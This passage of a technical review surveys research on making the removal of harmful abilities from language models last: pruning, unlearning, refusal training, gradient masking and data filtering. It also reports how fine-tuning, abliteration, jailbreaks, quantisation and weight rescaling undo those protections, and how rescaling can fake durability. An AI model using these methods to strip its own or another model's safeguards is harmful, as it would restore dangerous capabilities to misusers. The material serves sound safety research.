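The models then answered eight open-ended questions. An answer counted as emergent misalignment only if a judge rated it badly misaligned and coherent, and it fell outside the subject of the training. For example, risky financial advice did not count if the model had been trained on it.

The pruned models showed less emergent misalignment in every combination of model and subject. Deleting weights identified with one subject, such as bad medical advice, often reduced emergent misalignment after training on another, such as bad financial advice. Deleting random weights of similar size made no difference.

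These models had still learned the narrow behaviour. On a scale from 0 to 10 for how strongly an answer showed it, models without the harmful training scored 0.54 or less. After that training, the pruned and unpruned models scored similarly high, even on the 1,000 questions Orgad and colleagues had used to choose the weights.

The deletion kept some of its effect through 5,000 harmful examples, far more than the 30 that restored much of the harmful compliance, but it only limited how far the behaviour spread beyond the training subject. Orgad and colleagues had selected the weights because they contributed to bad advice on that subject, yet the model learned to give that advice just as well without them.

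The training also put little pressure on the model to restore the wider misalignment, because it could fit every example by giving bad advice on one subject. Someone who wanted a broadly misaligned model could train on examples from many subjects, which these experiments did not include. The results for training and pruning on the same subject may also somewhat overstate the benefit of pruning. Orgad and colleagues chose the settings that reduced emergent misalignment most in that case, so the results across subjects are a fairer test.

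Deleting the weights behind harmful compliance reduced emergent misalignment only occasionally, and the reductions were smaller. This control counts against an earlier version of the paper, which explained emergent misalignment by a single compact mechanism for harm. Orgad and colleagues now treat complying with harmful requests and emergent misalignment as distinct problems, so deleting the weights behind one may not fix the other. The deletions also had some side effects. In Qwen2.5-14B, removing the weights identified from extreme sports data significantly lowered scores on coding tests.

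### Telling recovery from fresh learning

If a model regains an ability after retraining, the ability may have been in the weights all along, or the model may have learned it again. Fast recovery suggests that the ability was still in the weights, but there is no natural standard for what counts as fast. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoid this problem by retraining the model on some of the removed facts and testing it on others.

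The experiment uses facts that are independent of one another. For example, learning that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 does not help anyone work out that Pac-Man came out in 1980. If a model retrained on the first fact gets the second right, then unless it guessed, the date was still in its weights.

Deeb and Roger consider a fact completely removed when a model's weights have zero mutual information with it, meaning that the weights would not differ in any predictable way if the fact had been different. For example, if the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, a model that has lost the date should end up with no predictable difference in its weights. Rosati and colleagues found that zero information does not guarantee slow relearning, which still applies when an attacker can train the model on the answer itself. In Deeb and Roger's test, the attacker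 does not have the answer, and no amount of training on unrelated facts can supply it.

The experiments applied three unlearning methods to the eight-billion-weight version of Llama 3. Gradient difference trains the model to make the unwanted text less probable while it continues to learn from other text. RMU, or representation misdirection for unlearning, disrupts the model's internal representations of the unwanted material. The third method trains the model on wrong answers. All three methods train the model further instead of deleting weights, so the results do not directly measure whether the effects of deletion last.

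Three sets of questions covered facts from pretraining: dates of twentieth-century events, general academic knowledge, and hazardous knowledge about biology and computer security. Deeb and Roger removed the hazardous questions that tested skills or overlapped with one another, which left 785 of 3,260. In each test they retrained the model on 628 questions and tested it on another 157. They expressed the result as a recovery rate:

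Recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

The rate was above 88% for every method on all three sets, in models that had lost no more than 5% of their accuracy on other material. Deeb and Roger also increased the strength of RMU on the dates until accuracy on other material fell to 25%, and retraining still recovered most of the removed facts. They recovered most of the lost accuracy in a model that RMU's developers had edited too, so a poor implementation is unlikely to explain the result.

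The recovery rate somewhat overstates how much information survived because it includes lucky guesses. The questions had four options, so guessing gives 25%. If the original model scored 70%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 62%. That is 37 points above guessing, compared with the original model's 45, which gives an adjusted recovery rate of about 81%. Even with this adjustment, most of the information had survived.

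### The corrected result for recently learned facts

A fourth set of questions tested facts that the model could not have known from pretraining. Deeb and Roger invented names and birth years, fine-tuned the model on them, and applied the same unlearning methods. In the first version of the paper, retraining brought these facts back too. A reviewer then asked about duplicate names, and some names did appear more than once with different birthdays. The result changed when Deeb and Roger replaced the duplicates and repeated the experiment.

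With the corrected data, the recovery rate was below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers. Accuracy was therefore also below 35%, since the original model cannot score more than 100%. RMU still left most of the facts recoverable.

Deeb and Roger also gave the same retraining to a model that had never learned any of the birthdays, and its best accuracy on the birthdays left out of the retraining was 31.2%. That is slightly above the 25% expected from guessing, probably because they reported the best result from many training runs. The models treated with the two more successful methods may therefore have known little or nothing about the birthdays.

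The other control checks whether the test can detect facts that are present but hidden. Deeb and Roger taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then trained only the second half to stop giving some of them. The first half did not change during this second step, so it still held the information. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on some of them raised accuracy on the rest to 83%. A low score in the main experiment therefore can't be explained simply by the test being unable to detect hidden birthdays, although the test might miss facts hidden in another way. For example, if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, uncovering some would not necessarily uncover the others.

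Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that further training can easily reverse. They tested only one set of fine-tuned facts, invented birthdays, which differ from real knowledge in other ways too. Still, the result suggests that experiments which teach a model artificial facts and then remove them may make unlearning look more thorough than it is. Knowledge that helps with dangerous tasks mostly comes from pretraining, where the same methods failed.

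### What a from-scratch control adds

Deeb and Roger accept that the test with independent facts does not work for skills such as coding. Harmful compliance has the same problem, because practice at answering one harmful request may help a model answer others.

To test whether deletion removed a skill, researchers need to compare the pruned model with one that never had the skill. They would train a second model from scratch on the same data with the relevant material left out, then retrain both models on the same examples. If the pruned model needs 30 examples to reach a level that the other reaches after 3,000, most of the skill survived the deletion. If both need 3,000, the pruned model has no measurable advantage.

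The comparison model should have the same general abilities as the pruned one. Pretraining alone made learning much faster in Rosati and colleagues' experiment with BERT-Tiny, so if researchers compared a pretrained model only with a model with random weights, almost any pretrained model would seem to be recovering something. Researchers would also have to tune the training settings for each model separately, since rescaling a model's weights can change how fast it learns without changing what it knows.

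Orgad and colleagues did not include this expensive control. Their experiment can therefore show that some knowledge behind harmful answers survived the deletion, but it cannot show how much less training an attacker would need to acquire the ability by starting from the pruned model.

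## Deletion compared with refusal training and unlearning

Refusal training, unlearning and deletion all tend to leave much of a model's knowledge in its weights. Researchers have at least partly reversed all three by fine-tuning on about 50 examples or fewer. They differ more in what else reverses them. For example, compressing a model can bring back knowledge that unlearning suppressed, but deleted weights stay at zero.

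### What remains once refusal is gone

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) measured how much dangerous ability refusal blocks. They studied Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion weights and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. They removed refusal by fine-tuning and, in all but the largest model, also by editing the weights directly. They used multiple-choice questions to test what the models knew about subjects relevant to weapons and cyberattacks, and open-ended dangerous requests to test whether the models would help.

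Removing refusal hardly changed what the models knew. On the biology questions, accuracy ranged from about 55% in the smallest Llama model to about 85% in the largest. Compliance with dangerous biology requests rose from typically under 5% to as much as 95%. Dombrowski and colleagues multiply the two figures:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

The score is a model's accuracy multiplied by its compliance rate. If compliance rises from 5% to 95%, the score rises from 0.04 to 0.81 for a model with 85% accuracy, and from 0.03 to 0.52 for one with 55% accuracy. The difference between the scores with and without refusal, called the safety gap, grew with model size in both model families.

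The measure is rough, because a model that guessed every answer would still be right 25% of the time, and choosing the right option is easier than giving workable instructions. Fine-tuning made the Llama models' answers to harmless questions worse, typically by 10 to 30 percentage points, although editing out refusal did not. But the accuracy figures alone show that refusal training had left the knowledge in place.

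### An early test of unlearning against refusal training

Unlearning targets the knowledge itself, so it should leave less of that knowledge in the model than refusal training does. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compared two unlearning methods with refusal training on Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion weights. One was RMU, which Deeb and Roger also tested. The other was negative preference optimisation (NPO), which trains the model to make unwanted answers less probable.

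They measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. The original model scored 64%, and guessing would score 25%.

| Test | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions asked normally | 30% | 30% | 28% |
| Specially optimised text added before the question | 54% | 46% | 49% |
| Selected weights deleted | 54% | 40% | 50% |
| Selected directions removed from the activations | 65% | 45% | 51% |
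| Fine-tuning on 5 examples of the removed material | 62% | 47% | 57% |
| Fine-tuning on 10 examples of other material | 62% | 53% | 57% |

The other material came from texts that the unlearning was supposed to leave alone, such as general biology. Ten such examples could not have taught the model the answers, yet they restored 92% of the accuracy lost to RMU, 80% of that lost to refusal training and 66% of that lost to NPO. Of the two unlearning methods, RMU was less durable than refusal training on this test and NPO was more durable.

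The refusal training was unusual, which limits the comparison. Łucki and colleagues trained the model to prefer a refusal to the correct answer on these subjects, which also lowered its multiple-choice accuracy. The ordinary refusal training in the Llama models did not lower their accuracy.

Unlearning disrupted the model's internal processing more than refusal training did. The most likely answer read from the model's intermediate layers was correct for 48% of questions after refusal training, compared with 39% after unlearning with NPO and 32% with RMU.

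In this experiment, deleting weights was a way to reverse unlearning. The deleted sets made up 0.9% of the weights for RMU, 2.0% for NPO and 2.4% for refusal training. Unlearning, like refusal, can therefore depend on a fairly small set of weights, even if the knowledge it suppresses is spread much more widely.

In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) reviewed research up to mid-2026, mainly on unlearning through further training. They found no family of methods that made a model equivalent to one retrained without the unwanted data.

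### What reverses each approach

The next table combines these results with those from experiments in earlier sections. The refusal training figures come from Wei and colleagues and from Dombrowski and colleagues, the unlearning figures from Łucki and colleagues and from Proud and Fram, and the deletion figures from Orgad and colleagues.

| Approach | Prompting | Direct edits | Fine-tuning on the removed behaviour | Fine-tuning on other data |
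|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Jailbreaks often work | Deleting under 3% of the weights disabled refusal | 51 harmful examples sharply raised compliance | After 100 ordinary examples, a model failed to refuse 94% of harmful requests |
| Unlearning | Optimised text recovered about half to two thirds of the lost accuracy | Removing directions from the activations recovered 45% to all of the lost accuracy | 8 examples restored at least half of the lost Perl performance | 10 examples recovered 66% to 92% of the lost accuracy |
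| Deletion of harmful compliance | Most jailbreaks failed, but many-shot prompts still worked on Llama | Disabling refusal exposed some remaining ability; no evidence on edits meant to restore the rest | 30 harmful examples restored much of the ability, often without usable detail | Harmfulness rose, but perhaps only because refusal weakened |

The studies used different models, attack budgets and measures of success, so the rows cannot be used to rank the approaches. For example, choosing the right answer from four options takes much less ability than writing a working program. A fair ranking would require testing all three approaches on the same model against the same attacks.

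### Three requirements for a useful removal

Proud and Fram, who work at the AI company Reflection, came closer to such a test in November 2026. They tried a range of existing methods on open models with 67 million to 8 billion weights, looking for one that met three requirements:

1. A developer can apply it to a finished model after an evaluation has found a dangerous capability.
2. It withstands fine-tuning and abliteration, an edit that removes the direction in a model's activations associated with refusal.
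3. It leaves other skills intact, including closely related ones with legitimate uses.

None of the methods met all three. The researchers used harmless stand-ins for dangerous capabilities, including Perl, geography questions and facts about film directors. Because Perl resembles Python and Bash, they could test those two languages to check whether an edit had removed only Perl. They allowed the share of problems solved in each to fall by less than ten percentage points.

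Their geography experiment had already shown that a model can refuse to name a capital and still pick it from a list. The film experiment produced a similar result after an attack. Proud and Fram used a defence meant to mislead attackers about which direction in the activations controls refusal. The defence passed their initial checks in five of twelve training runs, but abliteration then cut those five models' refusal rates from at least 98.6% to at most 3.1%.

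The five models could name the right director for 0% to 46% of films, compared with 57% to 61% for models without the defence. But they still ranked the right director first among four candidates for 94% to 99% of films. Proud and Fram accepted only attacks that kept this ranking accuracy at 90% or more, and they used different films for the two tests. The result therefore shows that some attacks preserved recognition, but does not measure how much the defence itself protected.

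Training models to keep refusing after abliteration did not protect their refusals from fine-tuning. Proud and Fram trained three models to refuse even when the refusal direction was missing, and gave three others ordinary refusal training. After abliteration, the strengthened models still refused 89% to 99.9% of the time, while the ordinary ones never refused. Fine-tuning reduced refusal to 20% or less in all six models within eight training steps. Eight steps was the shortest fine-tuning run tested, so the strengthened models may have kept refusing slightly longer than the others within those steps.

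### Sudden collapse and quick recovery

Removing the ability to write Perl was harder than removing film facts. Proud and Fram applied RMU to all 36 layers of Qwen3-8B and regularly tested the model on 33 Perl problems, with four attempts at each. Performance declined slowly for hundreds of steps. Then, within six steps, the number of working programs fell from about 60 of 132 (45.5%) to about 15 (11.4%).

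If performance drops this fast, a developer has little room for error in stopping after the model loses Perl but before its Python and Bash get worse. The probability the model assigned to correct Perl code was not a reliable warning, because the same fall in probability came with very different losses of working code under different methods. When Proud and Fram tried to stop all-layer edits at the right moment, three of five runs damaged Bash too much before reaching the Perl target. They then added Bash to the material the training was meant to preserve, but all five new runs still damaged Bash too much before reaching the target.

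Editing a single layer gave a more gradual decline. In all five runs, the researchers found a saved version of the model that had lost at least half of its Perl performance and still passed their checks for side effects. With edits to more layers, they found one in at most two of five runs. The wider edits also differed in which layers they changed and how strongly, so the number of layers may not be the only cause of the difference.

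Each of the five clean edits lost at least half of its effect after fine-tuning on eight examples. The narrow edits were therefore selective but easy to reverse. The broad edits usually failed because of their side effects, whether or not they would have lasted.

### Whether it helps to know where knowledge is

One possible remedy is to find the weights or internal features behind a capability before removing it. Proud and Fram tested four such methods, and none clearly outperformed less targeted edits.

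The first method splits a model's weights into components that it can delete separately. In a model with 67 million weights, Proud and Fram looked for components whose deletion would remove one of 34 facts without affecting the others. No setting worked, even on the facts used to find the components. Weak edits left the target fact in place, while stronger ones damaged the model's recall of other facts or its performance on general text. The method also sometimes selected the same components for different facts.

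A related method, applied to film facts in a model with 1.7 billion weights, did better than deleting random components. It lowered accuracy on the targeted facts from 90% to between 66% and 70% before accuracy on neighbouring film facts also fell. Untargeted RMU lowered accuracy by about 70 percentage points, but Proud and Fram did not check its side effects after a drop that large.

PISCES edits features associated with a concept. After it edited a Gemma model's knowledge of Harry Potter and Ireland, that knowledge was harder to recover than after RMU. But several edits to randomly chosen features also made recovery harder, so the benefit may have come from the type of edit rather than from finding the right features.

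The last experiment reset the input vectors for 140 names, reducing recall of related facts to 6%. Copying in vectors from another model brought recall back to as much as 82%. However, similar copying raised recall from 3% to 60% in a comparison model trained without those names, so the new vectors probably supplied much of the knowledge. The method also needs a separate token for each name, which most language models lack.

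These failures could mean that current methods look in the wrong place. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, tested whether knowing the right place would help. They used the fact that an MLP block's output is a weighted sum of learned vectors:

M = Σᵢ mᵢ vᵢ

vᵢ is one of the vectors, and mᵢ is how strongly the current text activates it. Lee and colleagues taught a model facts about invented authors while changing only a random 10% of these vectors, so they knew where the facts were stored. They then tried to remove the facts by training either those vectors or a different 10%.

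Knowing the location made no clear difference. Across two models and four unlearning methods, the balance between forgetting the target facts and keeping others was about the same for both sets of vectors. Each comparison used five runs, so the experiments could have missed a small advantage. Lee and colleagues conclude that a model can stop producing a fact through changes in many different places.

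But if unlearning changes weights other than the ones that store a fact, the fact may remain in the model. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) tested in *LACUNA* whether this makes the fact easier to recover. They taught models with one billion and seven billion weights the personal details of invented people, again restricting the details to known weights. An unlearning method that changed only those weights left the fewest email addresses recoverable after further fine-tuning. Standard methods were barely better than chance at changing the weights that stored the details.

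This suggests that location matters more for durability than for stopping a model from answering. The evidence is limited, though, because the best standard method was just as resistant for numerical details such as phone numbers. The methods also used different training objectives, and the attack fine-tuned only the last two layers, which is milder than fine-tuning the whole model. Boglioni and colleagues accept that knowledge may be less localised in ordinary models, where nobody has confined it to chosen weights.

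Some evidence also comes from ordinary models. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, found vectors associated with particular concepts in two open models. Standard unlearning hardly changed these vectors, while directly deleting them removed the associated knowledge. Some knowledge may therefore be localised enough to delete, even though the methods Proud and Fram tested did not reliably delete knowledge.

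### Why harmful compliance may be easier to separate

Orgad and colleagues removed much of a model's compliance with harmful requests by changing at most one weight in 100,000. This seems to conflict with Proud and Fram's results, possibly because the two groups targeted different kinds of ability. A model learns facts and programming skills during pretraining, along with everything else. Refusal training later treats harmful requests as a single group, which may concentrate some of the weights needed to answer them.

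Orgad and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since their method could not separate factual recall in the same way and generally worked better on models with safety training. However, Pochinkov and Schoots partly separated coding from general text in models without such training, so safety training cannot be the only source of separability.

The two groups also had different standards for success. Orgad and colleagues wanted to show that harmful compliance was partly separable, and their edited Llama model refused 70% of harmless questions about money. Proud and Fram would probably consider that too much damage to a neighbouring ability. The edit would probably not meet their durability requirement either, since 30 examples restored much of the harmful compliance. The only requirement it clearly meets is that a developer can apply it to a finished model.

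Researchers could test whether refusal training makes an ability separable by training one copy of a model to refuse requests for Perl programs and giving another copy the same amount of unrelated training. They would then use Orgad and colleagues' scoring method to delete the ability to write Perl from both copies. If refusal training does make an ability separable, Perl should be easier to remove from the copy that learned to refuse, even after the researchers disable its refusal. Proud and Fram did not try this scoring method on Perl.

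### Why rounding can undo unlearning but not deletion

The lower-precision format that developers commonly use for released models is bf16, with 16 bits for each weight. If the original weight w is already a bf16 value, a change Δ disappears when it is smaller than half the gap to the next available value:

bf16(w + Δ) = w if |Δ| < ½ × gap

Near 0.0123, neighbouring bf16 values are about 0.00006 apart. If unlearning changes a weight there by 0.00001, rounding to bf16 restores the original value. A change of 0.0001 survives, although its size may change slightly.

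This affected some of Proud and Fram's early attempts to remove Perl. Correct Perl solutions became much less probable during training, but the drop in the saved 16-bit copies was only about a seventh to just under half as large. The software also calculated differently when running the saved copies, so rounding the weights may not explain the whole difference. A developer who tests only the model in training could still overestimate how much the released version has lost.

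Compression to four bits is much coarser, because it leaves only 16 possible values for each weight within a block. Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (*Forgetting That Sticks*, 2026) found that typical unlearning changes were 47 to 828 times smaller than the narrowest gap between these values. Rounding therefore erases most of them, though a tiny change can still matter if the weight lies right next to a rounding boundary. They cite earlier work in which 4-bit compression restored up to 83% of the removed knowledge.

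Sadhu and colleagues propose enlarging each small change in selected layers enough that it should survive the rounding. In a Llama model with eight billion weights treated this way, compression reduced accuracy on the unwanted material by another four percentage points instead of restoring it.

Deletion does not need this correction. Changing a weight from 0.0123 to zero is a large change, and both bf16 and the 4-bit format that Sadhu and colleagues used can represent zero exactly, so rounding leaves the deleted weight at zero. But rounding still alters the other weights, and none of these studies tested whether a model pruned to remove harmful compliance behaves the same after compression.

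Even a very small training update can make a deleted weight nonzero again, because bf16 does not round the update away. If the weights are stored in four bits, a small update might round back to zero, but an attacker could make larger updates or leave the model uncompressed.

To measure how rounding affects recovery, Proud and Fram fine-tuned a model that had lost much of its Perl ability and compared the results before and after conversion to 16 bits. With eight examples and the lowest learning rate, the conversion removed 82% of the recovered performance. At learning rates at least ten times higher, the model kept almost all of its recovered performance wherever there was enough to measure. An attacker can choose a higher learning rate, so rounding is not a defence.

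The number of changes that rounding erases also does not reliably predict behaviour. In eight models fine-tuned to stop refusing, rounding erased 37% to 41% of the intended changes, but the number of harmful answers from each model changed by no more than eight out of 200.

### Repeating a removal after fine-tuning

A developer who keeps control of the weights can respond to fine-tuning by removing the ability again. McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, tested a cheap way to do this. Their unlearning method changes the weights by

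η G⁻¹ ∇L

Here L is the loss on the unwanted text, ∇L is the direction in weight space that raises this loss fastest, and η is the step size. G estimates how strongly changes to the weights affect the model's output on text it should still handle well. Multiplying by the inverse of G favours changes that make the unwanted text less probable but have little effect elsewhere.

McKinney and colleagues applied several such steps to Zephyr-7B, which reduced its accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 64% to 30%. Fine-tuning for 200 steps of eight examples each restored nearly all of the lost accuracy. The method held up better than RMU when the fine-tuning used Wikipedia articles, but not when it used documents related to the removed material. They say that the method does not effectively defend open-weight models.

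They then added the original unlearning change to the fine-tuned model:

θ(new) = θ(fine-tuned) + [θ(unlearned) − θ(original)]

Adding the stored change from unlearning to a fine-tuned model lowered its accuracy on the hazardous questions again, even if the fine-tuning had used the removed material. This restored only part of the original effect, but it worked better with the paper's own unlearning method than with the two others tested. A company that sells fine-tuning through its own servers could therefore add the stored change to each customer's model before making it available, instead of repeating the unlearning. The developer can't do this to copies of the weights that people have already downloaded.

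Repeating a deletion would be even simpler, since the developer would only need to store the positions of the deleted weights and set those weights to zero again. This should work if fine-tuning restored the behaviour through those weights. It would work less well if other weights had taken over, as happened when Wei and colleagues froze the weights most important to refusal. The developer would then have to score the weights again and find a new set to delete.

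## Training methods meant to make a removal last

A deletion can last much longer if the developer prepares for it while training the model. In a small experiment from December 2025, a model whose knowledge of biology was removed this way needed seven times as much retraining to relearn it as a model treated with ordinary unlearning. Leaving the biology out of the training data worked about as well. Methods applied after training offer weaker protection or damage the model's other abilities.

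### Reserving part of a model for one topic

Orgad and colleagues had to search finished models for the weights behind a behaviour. Lo and colleagues had found that pruned models relearn quickly, and Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Gradient Routing* that the difficulty of this search may be the reason. It is very hard to identify exactly the right part of a trained network, so a deletion is likely to miss some of it. Gradient routing avoids the search by having the developer decide before training where the model will store a topic.

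Cloud and colleagues tested the idea on a model with 28 million weights that they trained on simple children's stories. They treated any story containing words such as "tree" or "forest" as unwanted, which covered 20% of the data. The method had three steps:

1. Add extra neurons to some of the layers.
2. Train the model from scratch. On selected tokens in the unwanted stories, reduce the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, so that the extra neurons do most of the learning.
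3. Delete the extra neurons, then fine-tune briefly on the other stories to repair the damage.

They also applied the method to a model with 700 million weights. When they labelled only some of the unwanted stories, gradient routing removed the topic better than filtering out the labelled stories and training on the rest.

The likely reason is an effect they call absorption, in which the reserved part of the model also learns related material that nobody labelled. In another experiment, they made a model store what it learned about the word "California" in one of the numbers that represent each token. After training, that number was also closely associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although they had given those words no special treatment.

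### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. In every transformer block, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 or 4,096 MLP neurons for the unwanted topic. They then treated each training text according to its label:

| Training text | Weights used to make the prediction | Weights updated |
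|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the unwanted topic | All | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled as other material | All except the reserved weights | All except the reserved weights |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

For text on the unwanted topic, the training program calculates the gradient for every weight as usual, then replaces it with zero for all weights outside the reserved set. For text labelled as other material, it temporarily sets the reserved weights to zero, so the model learns to work without them. After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero.

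This version differs from the earlier one mainly in where the program blocks the gradients. Cloud and colleagues blocked them at the outputs of neurons, which also changes the updates that earlier layers receive and still lets the unwanted text alter some weights outside the reserved set. Shilov and colleagues block the update to each weight directly. In their tests, this removed more of the unwanted topic and did less damage to everything else.

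### What happens to mislabelled text

In their first experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million weights on stories in English and Spanish, then removed its knowledge of Spanish. They left some of the Spanish text unlabelled to see how much the rest of the model would learn from it.

With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, the model saw 144 million Spanish tokens without any protection. After the deletion, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on the English stories and only 965,000 Spanish tokens. Shilov and colleagues call the ratio of these two numbers leakage:

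leakage = 965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%

In the 64-million-weight model, leakage stayed below 2% even when 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. If a data filter had missed the same text, leakage would be 100% by definition, because the model would learn from all of it normally. Leakage was higher in smaller models, which suggests that the method may work better as models grow, although the largest model in this comparison was still tiny.

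Unlabelled text on the topic seems to change mainly the reserved weights because they already handle that topic. When Shilov and colleagues ran text through a trained model without blocking any gradients, Spanish text mostly changed the reserved weights, while English text mostly changed the others.

Spanish is an easy case because its vocabulary differs so much from English. The second experiment was closer to a real safety problem. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia and removed biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. An automatic classifier gave each article a single label, so biology in articles on medicine or chemistry went unlabelled.

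They compared the model trained with gradient masking to two models trained on filtered data. One filter removed only the biology articles, and a stricter one also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. The model with gradient masking was worse at predicting biology text than either of them. On the related subjects, it did better than the model with the strict filter and worse than the model with the biology-only filter. Its general performance also suffered slightly, and it would have needed 5% to 6% more computation to match an ordinary model.

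### How long the deleted biology took to return

Shilov and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on an equal mix of biology and other text until they predicted biology as well as a model trained on all of Wikipedia.

| How the biology was removed | Fine-tuning steps to recover | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
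| Filtering out biology and related articles | 350 | 92 million |
| Gradient masking, then deletion | 350 | 92 million |

The original training set held about 137 million biology tokens. Recovery took about two thirds as much biology text after gradient masking, compared with about a tenth after RMU. The argument that a deleted behaviour is easy to restore depends on relearning taking far less text than the original learning, which was not true of this model after gradient masking.

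Removal by setting weights to zero can therefore last, but it fails when the rest of the model still holds the knowledge or most of what supports it. The experiment does not show how much reserving the weights improves on ordinary deletion, because the comparison was with RMU, not pruning. A direct test would prune biology from an ordinary model of the same design, then retrain both that model and the one with reserved weights.

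The masked model's weaker general performance could also have slowed its recovery. To check this, Shilov and colleagues stopped training a filtered model early, when its general performance was equally weak, and fine-tuned it in the same way. In the later stages of fine-tuning, the masked model recovered at the same pace as a model with only the biology articles removed from its training data. Masking may therefore be about as durable as ordinary filtering, rather than slightly more durable, as the table suggests.

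The models were also too small to test for dangerous abilities, so Shilov and colleagues measured only how well the models predicted text. A developer has to choose the topic before training, so the method fails Proud and Fram's requirement that a removal should work on a finished model. But a single training run yields two models. The developer could keep the complete one for trusted users, such as medical researchers, and release the one with the reserved weights deleted.

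### Never learning the material

Data filtering is the most extreme form of this approach. If a model is never trained on the unwanted material, there is nothing to locate or delete in its weights.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested filtering training data on models with 6.9 billion weights, each trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They wanted the models to lack knowledge related to biological weapons, and measured this with questions on relevant but harmless biology. Their strong filter removed any document that contained at least two keywords from a list, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage.

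A second version used the same filter in the main stage, but in the final stage a small language model checked the documents that the keyword list had flagged, which reduced the share removed to 5%. The checking took less than 1% of the computation used for training. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of ability on unrelated subjects in either version.

Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the original multiple-choice questions right, against 25% for guessing, so a high score doesn't necessarily show knowledge. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also wrote a version in which the model rates each answer separately, without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version.

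O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of scientific papers about it. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected by the best existing post-training methods. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles did not raise the filtered models' scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that trains a model to scramble its internal representations of harmful text.

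O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors and used less than a thousandth as many tokens as the original training. Anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. The researchers expect the data to be harder to obtain, since the benchmark and documents they used cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would be harder to collect.

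### What filtering does not prevent

A filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the abstracts, but fine-tuning them and then supplying the abstracts defeated every combination of defences tested.

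This weakness matters most when a model can search the web. The risk is limited because a person who can find the right document can also read it without a model. A model might still add to the danger by explaining or combining several documents, but these questions did not test that.

Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. Other researchers had removed toxic and generally harmful text from training data, and O'Brien and colleagues found that the resulting models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, while a tendency to produce toxic text or attempt a harmful request does not depend on precise knowledge. If so, filtering could keep a model from learning the facts behind some dangerous answers, but it could not replace deleting the general tendency to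 comply with harmful requests.

### The rescaling test

In October 2026, Rosati and colleagues challenged the evidence that filtering makes relearning slow. They changed some of the weights in O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model and in the one with the strong filter, without changing any outputs.

This is possible because some pairs of weight matrices in an attention block affect the output only through their product. Doubling one matrix and halving the other does not change the output, but it changes how much each training step alters the model. Rosati and colleagues had already used this property to speed up relearning in BERT-Tiny.

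They fine-tuned each version on 1,172 multiple-choice questions from the biology benchmark, in 293 updates, and tested it on 100 others. The table shows the results from three runs for each version.

| Model | Training questions right | New questions right | Updates to reach 60% on training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
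| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

Rescaling eliminated the filtered model's disadvantage on the training questions. On new questions, it narrowed the 15-percentage-point gap between the models by about 9 points. The test had only 100 questions, so the remaining 6 points could be either a real effect of filtering or chance.

The last row of the table shows that durability tests in general can be misleading. The unfiltered model was trained on all the biology material, yet after rescaling it appeared more resistant than the filtered one. A developer could use rescaling to make a model look durable without removing anything, and an attacker could reverse it in a single pass over the weights.

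Rosati and colleagues say at one point that the resistance O'Brien and colleagues found is simply an artefact of how the weights are scaled. Their experiment supports a narrower conclusion, which they also state, about these particular runs and this amount of training. There are several reasons not to go further:

- They did not rescale the unfiltered model to learn faster. An attacker would choose the best scaling for either model, and the unfiltered one might then have moved ahead again.
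- The attack was far shorter than the 10,000 steps that O'Brien and colleagues used, and it trained on questions instead of scientific papers.
- The questions came from the full benchmark, so some of the improvement may have come from learning shortcuts such as choosing the longest answer.
- All versions used the same simple training method and the same learning rate.

A search found no published reply from O'Brien and colleagues. Their measurements still show that filtering withstood a long attack on the model as released. It is now uncertain how much of that resistance would remain if an attacker rescaled the weights first. The same uncertainty applies to gradient masking, since Shilov and colleagues compared recovery times without rescaling the models.

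### Moving the weights further away

If a developer finds a problem in a finished model, filtering the training data would mean retraining the model from scratch. Several groups have therefore tried to make unlearning more durable.

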